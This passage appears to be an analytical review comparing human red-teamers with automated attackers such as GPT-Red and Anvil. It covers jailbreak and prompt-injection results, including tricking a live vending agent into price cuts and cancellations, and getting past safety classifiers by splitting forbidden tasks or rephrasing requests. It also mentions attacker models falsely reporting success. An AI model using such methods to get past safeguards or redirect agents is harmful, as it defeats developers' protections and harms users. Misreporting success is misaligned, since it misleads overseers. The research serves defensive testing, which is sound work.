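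Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment shows that jailbreaking many widely used models of the time took no skill beyond writing instructions for a reasoning model. They also conclude that a single reasoning model can now do what once took a team of skilled red-teamers, but the experiment can't show this because it had no human attackers. It also leaves open whether people would have done better against Claude 4 Sonnet, which complied with only two of the 70 requests.

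### A crowd against an adaptive search

*The Attacker Moves Second* comes closest to a direct contest between people and an adaptive program. Its researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter the input or output, and some set a trap that works only if the attacker doesn't know a secret.

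The team chose whichever automated method seemed most promising for each defence. It used reinforcement learning on four defences, and on one of these it also used an attack guided by the model's internal gradients. These methods succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against the two jailbreak defences. The team tested eight defences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle email, messages and travel bookings. Against these it used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly revised the more promising earlier attempts.

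The search broke most of these defences in more than 90% of scenarios, but its success rate depended on which model was being defended. One defence, Spotlighting, marks which parts of the text the agent should trust. The search succeeded in 99% of scenarios when Spotlighting protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 47% when it protected GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, the search still failed against GPT-5 Mini in a quarter of scenarios.

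The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Entrants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised the text. Extra prizes for the shortest successful attack on each challenge gave people a reason to keep improving an attack after it had worked. The researchers report that entrants beat every challenge.

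People and the search attacked the same target in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The crowd clearly beat the program, but the best of the three individuals beat it by only two scenarios in 29, which could easily be chance. The researchers point out that up to several hundred people made independent starts on each scenario, whereas the search started only once.

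### Other differences between the two sides

*The Attacker Moves Second* explains in an appendix that comparing people with programs is hard partly because human skill varies widely, so the average contest entrant is a poor measure of what people can do. Small studies have the same problem. Among the isiZulu speakers in Marx and Dunaiski's experiment, individual success rates ran from 29% to 79%, and the weakest did worse than the machine-translated replay. The experiment had only three people per language, so replacing one could change the result.

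The second reason is that people and programs differ in cost per try. None of the five studies gave the two sides the same amount of money. Li and colleagues limited people by time and programs by number of steps, and there is no obvious way to convert one limit into the other.

People and programs also get different feedback. In the AgentDojo contest, people could see the agent's reasoning and actions. The search received the agent's output and a second model's score for each attempt, and when it attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence that the text was malicious. A person typing into a commercial chatbot gets only a reply. But more information doesn't guarantee success. Two of the six programs in the 2024 study had full access to the target's internals, and neither broke RR on more than 3% of requests.

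Knowing how a defence works can matter more. Contest entrants weren't told which defences were present, or whether there were any, but the attacker trained by reinforcement learning received a description of each defence from the paper that proposed it. Against a defence called MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with them.

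Effort is harder to measure. In the same contest, 9.3% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when it had no defence, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard was screening its input. A filter that only blocks text can't make an agent easier to attack, so the difference must come from who was attacking, how often they resubmitted something that worked, or what they had learned by then. If those factors can more than double a success rate, small differences between people and programs in contest data are very weak evidence that either is better at attacking.

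A program's score also depends on who writes its instructions. Kritz and colleagues couldn't get DeepSeek-R1 to attack at all, because it treated the request as one for harmful content and refused. Hagendorff and colleagues used different instructions and found it was the best of their four attackers. A program's poor score may therefore show only that the researchers prompted it badly, whereas human red-teamers rarely get instructions so bad that they misunderstand their role.

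The way attacks are judged can favour either people or programs. Li and colleagues held people to a stricter standard than programs, so their figures probably understate the human lead. Kritz and colleagues found that attacker models often declared success when they had failed, so they had a separate model check every claimed jailbreak.

### How far adaptation explains the human lead

The explanation fits the two studies that restricted the programs most. People led by a wide margin when the program could send only one message, and by about 12 points when it replayed a whole conversation regardless of the target's replies. It also fits the result on GPT-4o, where people had no visible lead over a model that could converse and learn from its failures. But the size of the lead also depends on the target. Against DERTA, the 2024 study's six programs combined came within 20 points of the red-teamers,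 even though none could send more than one message per conversation.

A program can adapt without holding a long conversation, a distinction the explanation misses. PAIR, one of the programs in the 2024 study, adapted by using a language model to rewrite a request after each refusal, though the target saw every version as a fresh conversation. It broke RR and LAT on less than 6% of requests. The attacker that later broke Circuit Breakers every time also seems to have sent each input separately, so conversation length can't explain why it did better. It made at least 160 tries per request, trained on the results and had more informative scores, and it probably started from a better model. The finding that extra cycles helped while extra turns eventually hurt also suggests that conversation length isn't the main factor. A program needs many informative tries and the ability to use them, and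 a long conversation is only one way to get those tries.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* showed that static programs have become even weaker opponents, since fixed obfuscation almost always failed. A new study comparing people with fixed prompts would probably show a large human lead, but that result would have little bearing on the programs developers now use. Every attacker model in the five experiments dates from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer attackers such as GPT-Red.

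The explanation is weakest for the 29 AgentDojo scenarios. The search could adapt over hundreds of queries, yet the crowd broke nine scenarios that the search missed. More steps would probably not have helped, since most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Restarting the search might have helped, because the researchers saw large differences between runs. If each run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, three runs would break 97% of them, though the true gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others. Nobody gave the search as many starts as the crowd had people, so the crowd may have broken the nine scenarios through ideas that only people had, or just because more people were trying.

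## Developers' head-to-head tests of 2026

Most of the programs in those experiments were general-purpose models that researchers had told to attack, or systems built for a single paper. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built an attacker for regular use on their own products and compared it with people. Both report that the program won by a wide margin. OpenAI's GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. Anthropic's Anvil tries to get a Claude model to give forbidden help without setting off its safety classifiers.

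### How GPT-Red learned to attack

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards* (2024) reports that attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat themselves, while attackers that researchers only prompt vary more but succeed far less often. The 2022 attacker kept returning to invisibility because its target never changed, so an attack that worked once kept working and the attacker gained nothing by looking for another.

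GPT-Red's targets did change, because OpenAI trained it by self-play. The attacker and a varied collection of defender models learned at the same time by playing against each other. The scenario for each round specified what counted as a successful attack and what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page, part of a file or the output of a tool. In the bookshop, GPT-Red would write one of the customer reviews, and the defender would be the assistant.

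GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, such as the assistant obeying an instruction in the review. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the customer's task. The task is included because the assistant could otherwise learn to resist attacks by ignoring every review, which would make it useless. As a result, both sides do badly in a round where the assistant resists the attack but never recommends a book.

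As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning reward, so GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied ones. Having many defenders probably helped too, since an attack that exploited a quirk of one model would earn little reward against the others. GPT-Red could still repeat an attack, but it would earn reward only until the defenders learned to resist it.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, starting with a model that had not been trained to hack. The self-play used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a usable product. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't plan to release GPT-Red.

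### What the 84% and the 13% count

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a prompt injection contest that 464 people entered. OpenAI built an internal copy of the contest to compare GPT-Red with people. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%.

Both numbers are shares of scenarios. A 13% share of attempts would be implausibly high, because entrants in the original contest succeeded in only 3.2% of their attempts across all models. It's less clear whose successes the 13% includes, but the most natural reading is that at least one person in the crowd succeeded in 13% of the scenarios. GPT-5.1 would then have been remarkably hard for people to attack, since the same crowd broke even the well-defended Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of the main scenarios.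 If OpenAI instead averaged over individual attackers, the crowd as a whole may have succeeded in many more than 13% of the scenarios, and it would trail GPT-Red by less.

OpenAI probably used a subset of the contest's list or averaged over repeated runs, because no whole number of successes out of all 41 behaviours rounds to 84%, and none out of the 37 scenarios in the contest's main rounds rounds to 13%.

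OpenAI doesn't give an attempt budget for either side, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better attacks and how much from more attempts. If every attempt were independent and every scenario equally hard, attackers who break 13% of scenarios would need about 13 times as many attempts to break 84%, because 0.87 to the power of 13 is about 0.16. The true multiple would be much larger because scenarios vary in difficulty. In the original contest, people made some 320 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5. If they made a similar number on GPT-5.1, an attacker no better than the crowd would have needed well over 4,000 attempts per scenario to reach 84%. A program can make that many, so more attempts could still explain much of the gap.

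GPT-Red and the contest entrants seem to have had similar feedback, since both could see the target's responses and revise their attacks. But GPT-Red had already trained by attacking OpenAI's models, whereas most entrants had to learn how GPT-5.1 behaved during the contest, while also attacking about a dozen other targets. GPT-5.1 also had no preparation for this kind of attacker, because OpenAI only began using GPT-Red's precursors to train its production models starting with GPT-5.3.

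The contest's prizes came to $40,000, and a training run on the scale that OpenAI describes must have cost far more. The contest would almost certainly have been the better value for testing one model once. But OpenAI pays for the training only once and can then attack every new model for the price of running GPT-Red, while each new contest costs about as much as the first. OpenAI also wanted far more attacks than a contest can supply, because it uses them as training data.

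Even with these doubts, the result is hard to dismiss. It reverses the outcome of the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where the crowd beat an automated search. The two contests had different targets and rules, and that search used a general-purpose model without special training. GPT-Red's training probably explains much of the reversal, although its budget may also have mattered.

### Live agents, and what GPT-Red does badly

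OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real product. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents do practical jobs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office through an agent called Vendy. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a simulated agent that closely resembled Vendy. It attacked the simulated agent, revised its attacks based on the agent's actions, and then used the resulting attack on the real Vendy.

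GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item in stock to 50 cents, the minimum allowed. It also got Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI told Andon Labs about the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when OpenAI published.

The trial is good evidence that GPT-Red can damage a working system with only partial knowledge of its model and software. It gives little evidence of how GPT-Red compares with people, because OpenAI reports no human attempt on the same machine. A skilled person who could practise on an accurate simulator might also have succeeded. Few real attackers would have such a simulator, although some could build one.

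OpenAI ran a separate test to measure how much the special training had added. It compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that it had only prompted to attack. Each attacker had to make Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, send private data to an outsider while running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red succeeded in more of the scenarios and used fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The test had only 10 scenarios, so the size of GPT-Red's lead is uncertain. But if training does make this much difference, the 2024 and 2025 studies that used prompted models probably understated what automated attackers could do with enough investment.

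Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red was "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" compared with a human red-teamer, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Its strength seems to be trying many versions of an attack until it finds the most effective one for a given situation. OpenAI concedes that GPT-Red isn't very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation with the target, which human attackers handle easily. It is also still weak at using images, which can carry planted text to a model that reads them.

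Neither weakness would have hindered GPT-Red much in the contest replica. A prompt injection usually has to work through one piece of planted text, so the attacker can revise between attempts but can't hold a conversation. The 84% therefore comes from a format that suits GPT-Red. In the 2024 study of defended Llama models, more than 90% of the human red-teamers' successful attacks took several turns, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of GPT-Red with people on multi-turn attacks.

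OpenAI says that people find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and that GPT-Red finds attacks that people miss. One way the company combines the two is to have GPT-Red look for all the variations of an attack that a person has devised. Mulla and colleagues recommended the same division of labour after studying Crucible, but GPT-Red is a much more capable attacker than the scripts in their data.

### Anvil and the biology bounties

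Anvil, an automated attacker that Anthropic described in November 2026, has no trouble with long conversations. GPT-Red's trouble with them therefore probably comes from how OpenAI trained it, not from a general limit on automated attackers. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives Anvil's results in detail.

Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel to attack the target model and its classifiers. Researchers can optionally supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or asking in a foreign language. Each session reads the target's replies and adjusts its next message. Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic tool called the Investigator Agent. It relies mainly on Claude's general ability to reason and plan, whereas OpenAI focused on training a model specialized for attacks.

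An automated red-teamer's tools also matter a great deal. Anthropic's best previous system could rewind a conversation and try a different message, but had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores or exploring complicated strategies. With similar budgets, it succeeded on 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks (60%), while Anvil succeeded on 118 (95%).

Anthropic built Anvil because it has only hours or days to test a model's safeguards before release, while attackers can spend weeks or months looking for a weakness afterward. It had relied mainly on outside contractors and on bug bounties, which pay people for the weaknesses they report, but these people found less and less as the safeguards improved. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, participants worked for a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight test questions and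 weaker ones for three more.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares Anvil with the bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Both used the same eight questions against three generations of production classifiers, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. For each pair, Anthropic compared Anvil's most severe finding with the best human submission. Anvil won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

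Using the best human submission rather than the average gives the human side the full benefit of having many participants. But the 24 pairs amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests, because they repeat the same eight questions and successive generations of a classifier probably share weaknesses. An attack that beat the human record on one generation therefore had a good chance of doing so on the next.

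The speeds are also hard to compare because the 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time and many sessions ran at once, so the total amount of work could have been large. However, 智东西 reports that at equal numbers of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average than people's. This makes it unlikely that Anvil won only by trying more often, but OpenAI's figures don't rule that out for GPT-Red.

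The human effort was small, though. Over seven weeks, 430 hours comes to about 61 hours a week, or one and a half people working full time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's first classifier bounty took about 4,720 hours, more than ten times as much. Anthropic says its bounty programme has hundreds of participants, but if this bounty was typical, most of them spent little time on it.

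Anthropic also compared the best two of the few universal jailbreaks people had submitted in the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's had higher average and maximum severity. Five jailbreaks are thin evidence about whether people or Anvil are generally better at finding them, but the comparison shows that Anvil can produce templates that work on many questions. Such templates are more dangerous in a real attacker's hands than an answer to one question, and more likely to point to a structural flaw in the classifier.

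Anvil produced more severe results than people did, but when Anthropic sorted the attacks by strategy, it found that people had used several that Anvil hadn't.

### Cyberattacks and hidden reasoning

Unlike a biology question, which takes one good reply, each cybersecurity test required the target to complete a whole task in a simulated environment, such as exploiting an old flaw in a web browser, without setting off the classifiers. 智东西 reports that Anvil got a guarded Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks on four sets of tests. On the hardest set, it needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards meant that an attack needed up to 28 times as many messages, but they seldom prevented it.

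Anthropic then invited outside experts to attack six of the tasks on each of four model set-ups, again making 24 pairs. The experts tried 22 of them and reported success on 11. Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weak or no safeguards to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's strict definition of success requires the guarded target to carry out every step itself. By that standard, the experts succeeded on two pairs, which lowers their success rate from 50% to 9%. Anvil succeeded on all 24, and its first success on each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

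The strict definition makes sense for measuring the classifiers. If an unguarded model wrote the dangerous code, the guarded one may have contributed little, so the attack may not show that its classifiers failed. But a criminal wouldn't care which model wrote which part. An attack that gets the harmless-looking pieces from a well-guarded model and the rest from another could do just as much damage, and a developer would want to know about it.

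The definition may also have been harder on the experts than on Anvil. If they didn't know that help from other models would disqualify an attack, they had no reason to avoid it, and some of the nine might have succeeded without it. Anvil is a Claude model running without the usual safeguards, and it can do much of the planning. Anthropic reasonably required the target to execute every step, but an attacker that understands the task can break it into steps in ways that a less knowledgeable person couldn't. The experts presumably understood the tasks well, so Anvil's advantage may have been slight.

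Even by the experts' own count, Anvil scored 24 out of 24, against 11 out of 22. Anvil leads whichever of the disputed definitions is used, though the size of its lead changes.

The budgets may also have differed. 智东西 also describes two outside teams that spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If this was the same exercise, the teams averaged about 1,900 requests for each pair they tried. Anvil needed 1,000 to 10,000 messages for most tasks on a guarded Opus 5, so the experts may often have stopped before Anvil would have succeeded.

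In the remaining comparison, attackers tried to make guarded models reveal their hidden reasoning as the models solved problems in mathematics, science and programming. A model writes this reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic withholds it from users. A grader scored each leak for completeness, and only leaks above a set threshold counted as substantial.

| | Human experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
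| Requests in total | about 2.04 million | about 132,000 |
| Requests before the first substantial leak | about 102,200 | 435 |
| Most serious leak | similar | similar |

The headline of 智东西's report comes from the middle row, where 435 is about 1/235 of 102,200. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 tasks by the time it had made as many requests as the experts needed for their first substantial leak.

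The experts must have used programs to send those requests. They took a little over 27 hours to find their first substantial leak, so they averaged more than 3,700 requests an hour, or about one a second. The test therefore compared people who had automated their attacks with a model that ran its own. The ratio of 235 also exaggerates Anvil's advantage, because people who send requests by script have little reason to limit them, while Anvil has to reason about each message and so sends fewer.

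A first success is also a noisy basis for comparison, because it can depend on one lucky attempt. In other tests of the same kind of safeguard, Anvil needed about 1,250 to 9,000 requests, depending on the model and safeguard version, before half of its sessions had produced a substantial leak. The 38 tasks are better evidence of its lead than the 435 requests. Anthropic attributes the advantage to efficiency and breadth, because the worst leaks the two sides found were about equally serious.

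### How fair the comparisons were

Each company designed the test, supplied the target, ran its own attacker and reported the score. Both had reasons to want a good result, since OpenAI was presenting GPT-Red as a way to make its models safer and Anthropic had publicly set itself the goal of outperforming its bounty participants. Neither company has released its attacker, for good reason, so nobody outside can repeat the comparisons. Even if the numbers are accurate, the choice of tests could be favourable, because a company that had tried several comparisons would be keener to publish the ones its system won.

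The attackers also come from the same families as their targets. GPT-Red trained by attacking OpenAI's models, and Anvil consists of Claude sessions attacking Claude. Models with similar training may be swayed by similar arguments and classify similar requests as harmless, which could help an attacker predict what will get through. Neither comparison with people included a target from another company, so they can't show how large this benefit is. That hardly matters to the developers, who need to find weaknesses in their own models. It matters more to an outside evaluator who must test models from several companies and may not have a matching attacker for each.

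Unequal access is a more serious problem because it could directly account for some of the lead. Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores. An attacker can see from the scores whether a change made a message look more or less suspicious, even when the classifier blocks both versions, and can use this to improve step by step. Someone who sees only that a message was blocked has to guess which changes help. Participants in the standing bounty get free use of a model for testing, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but if they could see only its replies, they had much less information than Anvil.

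Anthropic has found that access helps people too. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government red-teamers found more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access. The company let them test prototypes of its safeguards before launch and gave them versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Bounty hunters with the same access and the classifiers' scores would probably have done better than those in the biology comparison.

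Anvil may also have benefited from what people had already found. Anthropic judged the comparison complete in October, after the last bounty had ended, and its researchers could give Anvil starting strategies. If any of those strategies came from bounty submissions, Anvil was partly improving on human work, as the model attackers did in Kritz and colleagues' experiment. That would still be useful to Anthropic, but the result would be weaker evidence that Anvil could replace the people who supplied the ideas.

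Pay could also explain some of the decline that Anthropic saw in what people found. Bounty hunters mostly work in their spare time and earn nothing unless they succeed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. If a hunter thinks that 40 hours of work would give her a 1% chance of winning $25,000, her expected pay is $250, or $6.25 an hour, and most skilled people could earn more elsewhere. When a developer strengthens its safeguards and her chance falls to 0.1%, her expected pay falls to about 63 cents an hour and she will probably stop. The bounty then records fewer human successes, even though her ability hasn't changed.

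The prizes can also encourage people to pursue a different goal from the one the comparison measures. In its standing programme, Anthropic asks for universal jailbreaks. If the 2026 bounties paid on similar terms, it made sense for people to look for a broad template, even if it drew only moderately detailed answers. Anthropic then scored them on how severe their best result was for each separate question, and they may not have known that it would.

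Anthropic has a good reply to most of this, because bounties and contractors were the human methods it had relied on. It was deciding whether a program could do better than its existing arrangements, which included part-time hunters, limited access and uncertain pay. An ideal team of full-time experts with every tool might beat Anvil, but Anthropic would have to recruit and pay that team before every release. Even if the team found slightly more, it might not finish in the hours or days available.

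The cybersecurity test supports the reply. The humans in it were expert teams rather than casual hunters, yet they lost to Anvil by a wide margin even by their own count of successes. Low effort and uncertain pay are therefore unlikely to explain all of Anvil's lead in biology, although access could still explain part of its lead in both tests.

The reply is less convincing about how good people can be. To test that, a developer would have to pay skilled red-teamers by the hour, show them the classifiers' scores, let them use an unguarded model as an assistant and give them as many requests as the program gets. Neither company has published such a test. It would cost little compared with a large training run, and the experts who sent two million requests by script have already shown that people will use whatever tools they can get.

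## How varied and how new the attacks are

Anvil beat Anthropic's bounty hunters on the severity of its best attacks, but in principle it could have done that with a single strategy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set the goal that the program's findings be more substantial than the bounties' "in aggregate", which doesn't require them to be varied. But a developer that fixes only what its own attacker finds stays exposed to the strategies that attacker never tries, so it needs to know how many kinds of attack people and programs each produce, and whether any are new.

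### How researchers measure diversity

Suppose a customer of the bookshop plays the same game about a hundred novels, rewording it each time. Her messages use one strategy, and the shop could probably stop them all with one fix. 0DIN's *Strategies*, a page from a bug-bounty programme for AI, separates a strategy from the techniques that carry it out. It treats different ways of encoding a request as one strategy, even though two encodings of the same sentence may look nothing alike.

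The simplest measures of diversity compare only wording. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) count a successful attack as unique if its overlap in bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) with every earlier success is below one third, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. This removes near-copies, but a thorough paraphrase still counts as a new attack.

Researchers can detect most paraphrases with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They average the similarity over all pairs of attacks, and a value near 1 means that the attacks are nearly alike. But embeddings reflect subject matter as well as strategy. The customer's game about a romance might get a quite different embedding from the same game about a thriller, and two unrelated tricks for learning how the thriller ends might get similar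 ones.

Hu and colleagues also cluster the embeddings of up to 1,000 successful attacks and count the clusters, separately for each language and each category of forbidden content. They describe the clusters as topics, so an attacker who used one strategy on many harmful subjects would score well.

To count strategies, someone has to read the attacks and decide which ones work in the same way, so the total depends on how fine the distinctions are. *Red Teaming overview*, an anonymous survey, credits a 2024 project called WildTeaming with finding 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics in real chat logs. Anthropic's comparison of people with Anvil has 54 strategies. The chat logs may well contain more varied attacks, but much of the difference could come from how finely each team distinguished them.

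A count also ignores how evenly an attacker uses its strategies. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and one solution is to square each species' share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Ten strategies used equally often give 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of attacks and the others 1% each, the result is 1.2. The 2022 attacker that put "invisible" in 78% of its questions could score at most 1.6 if those questions all count as one strategy, however varied the rest were.

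Developers probably care most about what still works after they have fixed the first strategies. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AUTO-RT*. They trained one small model to invent strategies, while another turned each strategy into a request. They scored the 100 best strategies on requests kept out of training, defended the target against the first round of strategies, and attacked again. The table gives averages over 16 small open models. AutoDAN is an older program that evolves new attacks from jailbreaks that people wrote.

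| Attack | Success in first round | Similarity of strategies (lower is more varied) | Success after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates written by people | 37.4% | 0.36 | 13.2% |
| AutoDAN | 55.2% | 0.86 | 17.9% |
| Auto-RT | 38.4% | 0.52 | 38.2% |

The human templates are the most varied of the three when measured by embeddings, yet their success fell by almost two thirds after the patch. The templates are a fixed collection, while Auto-RT can search for new attacks in the second round. Nobody was asked to write new templates for that round, so the result doesn't show that people run out of ideas, and it doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Auto-RT has "near-human-level sustained attack capabilities".

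Success after patching, too, depends on more than how diverse the attacks are. On R2D2, a model with its own targeted defence, Auto-RT's success rate rose from 12% to 42% after the patch. Either the second search was better than the first or the patch weakened the model in some other way.

### Why programs repeat themselves, and what helped

Rewarding an attacker only for success tends to produce the repetition that OpenAI complained about in 2024. Suppose three strategies work 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among them succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 40% if it uses only the first. Any mixture does worse than the best strategy alone, so training for success pushes the attacker towards one strategy unless something else counteracts this.

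OpenAI rewarded attacks for being different, while Liu and colleagues penalised repetition and stopped an attempt early if its strategy resembled previous ones. They also gave partial credit for strategies that worked only on a weakened copy of the target, because an attacker searching for new strategies may otherwise go a long time without a success to learn from.

Varying the attacks can lower their success rate only slightly. The arithmetic above assumes that the attacker already knows its best strategy, but an attacker that explores may find a better one. Against Mistral 7B, a program that learned by imitating successful attacks succeeded 55% of the time in the first round, compared with 53% for Auto-RT. After the patch, the imitator's rate was 10% and Auto-RT's was 49%. A developer who had compared only the first-round scores would have judged the two about equally useful.

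Starting from human ideas doesn't guarantee variety. AutoDAN began with human jailbreaks and had the highest first-round success of the three attacks in the table, but its strategies were by far the most alike. Hu and colleagues also criticise the limited diversity of earlier methods that depend heavily on human-written strategies. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports that users of earlier systems had to add new strategies by hand as researchers published them.

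Jailbreak-Zero, a program that Hu and colleagues built at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from a description of the forbidden content and uses no human strategies. Before training it further, they remove near-duplicates from its training examples so that the most common successes don't crowd out the rest. Even without this training, it broke GPT-4o on 99.5% of HarmBench requests and Claude 3.5 on 96.0%. The attackers that Kritz and colleagues studied, which could draw on human strategies, reached 97.5% and 60.5%. The comparison is uneven, because Jailbreak-Zero generates 1,000 to 10,000 candidate attacks at once, while Kritz's attackers had at most 90 conversations per request. Still, attackers evidently didn't need human strategies to break models of that generation.

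Hu and colleagues found that an attack's success, diversity and resemblance to real users' messages trade off against one another when the budget is fixed. They suggest that developers favour success when looking for risks and diversity when collecting material for safety training. A single score for an automated attacker can mislead, because the same program may be tuned for success or for diversity.

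A target that learns should also discourage repetition, as argued for GPT-Red in the previous section. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) supports this on a smaller scale. When one model learned to attack and defend at the same time, its attacks became 17.8% more diverse by an embedding measure. The gain is modest and the measure partly reflects subject matter, so this is weak evidence that self-play produces new strategies.

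### The strategies that people and Anvil used

Anthropic's comparison is more informative about people because it sorts attacks from both sides by strategy. Researchers sampled attack records from the human testers and from Anvil. Claude then summarised how the attacks worked and grouped them into 54 strategies. 智东西 reports the results, including the scores each group of attacks received.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies | Scores |
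|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher on 21 |
| Only people | 18 | median 0.38 |
| Only Anvil | 6 | median 0.65 |

People used a wider variety of attacks than Anvil, although they lost 23 of 24 comparisons on severity. They used 48 of the 54 strategies, and Anvil used 36. 智东西 emphasises that Anvil reproduced most of what people had found, and Anvil did use 30 of their 48 strategies. But it missed the other 18, while people missed only 6 of Anvil's 36.

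Anvil usually executed the shared strategies better, by a split of 21 to 9. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so Anvil's lead is probably real. But on up to nine of the strategies, people did better on average, despite having less time and probably less access.

The low median score for the strategies only people found may understate their value, because each score reflects both how good the idea was and how well the attacker carried it out. When people and Anvil used the same strategy, people often carried it out less well, so some of the 18 that only people found might score much higher if Anvil used them. Anthropic could easily test this by giving Anvil those strategies to start from, but 智东西 describes no such test. The median for Anvil's own strategies is also based on only six of them. A developer worries more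 about the most dangerous strategy than the middle one, and the medians don't show which group contains it.

Suppose Anthropic could completely block any strategy it knew about. With Anvil alone, 18 strategies would remain open, with a median score of 0.38. With the bounty hunters alone, only six would remain, but they would typically be more serious, with a median score of 0.65. Using both would block all 54, so the bounty hunters still added to what Anvil found, at least in this sample.

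One reason for the difference may be that people vary more than Anvil's sessions do. A bounty attracts chemists, programmers and hobbyists with different habits, while every Anvil session starts with a Claude model. In the cybersecurity tests, Anvil relied mainly on two strategies: dividing a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, and rephrasing or translating a request until it got through. In more than 84% of those sessions, it made at least five consecutive attempts to find wording that the classifier would accept. The biology attacks may have been spread more evenly across strategies, but the cybersecurity figures show that a program can succeed almost every time with very few.

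The two sides may also have had different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares instructions from earlier red-teaming exercises and finds that those for people tend to focus on a particular domain and often specify the expertise required, while those for AI agents tend to describe harm in general. If the same was true here, some of the 18 human strategies could be due to better instructions, and Anthropic could narrow the gap by rewriting Anvil's.

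### How many strategies neither side found

Researchers can also use the overlap to estimate how many strategies both sides missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

In Anthropic's data, people's 48 strategies are the marked fish and Anvil's 36 are the second catch. Thirty of the 36, or 83%, are marked. If people found 83% of all the strategies, the total is

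48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58.

The two sides found 54 strategies between them, so about four would remain unseen. This figure is calculated from the published counts and is not Anthropic's own estimate. Even if all the calculation's assumptions held, the standard error would be about 2.5 strategies, so the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about eight.

The method assumes that the two catches are independent. They would not be if any of Anvil's starting strategies came from the bounties, or if both sides had read the same published jailbreaks. If Anvil got ten of the 30 shared strategies from people and would otherwise have missed them, its independent catch would be 26 strategies, 20 of which people also found. The estimated total would then rise to 48 × 26 / 20 ≈ 62, leaving about eight unseen.

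Easy strategies also make the estimate too low. If some fish swim into every net, the second catch will contain many marked fish even when most of the fish in the lake have never been caught. Suppose that 24 of the shared strategies were so obvious that both sides were bound to find them. Of the remaining, harder strategies, people found 24 and Anvil found 12, with six found by both, which gives an estimate of 24 × 12 / 6 = 48. Adding the 24 easy ones makes 72, so 18 strategies would be unseen instead of four.

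The estimate of four is more likely to be too low than too high, because most jailbreaks build on widely known ideas and some ideas are easier to think of than others. It could still be too high if some strategies suit a program that can make many attempts and others suit a person with specialist knowledge, since the two sides would then overlap less than independent searches would.

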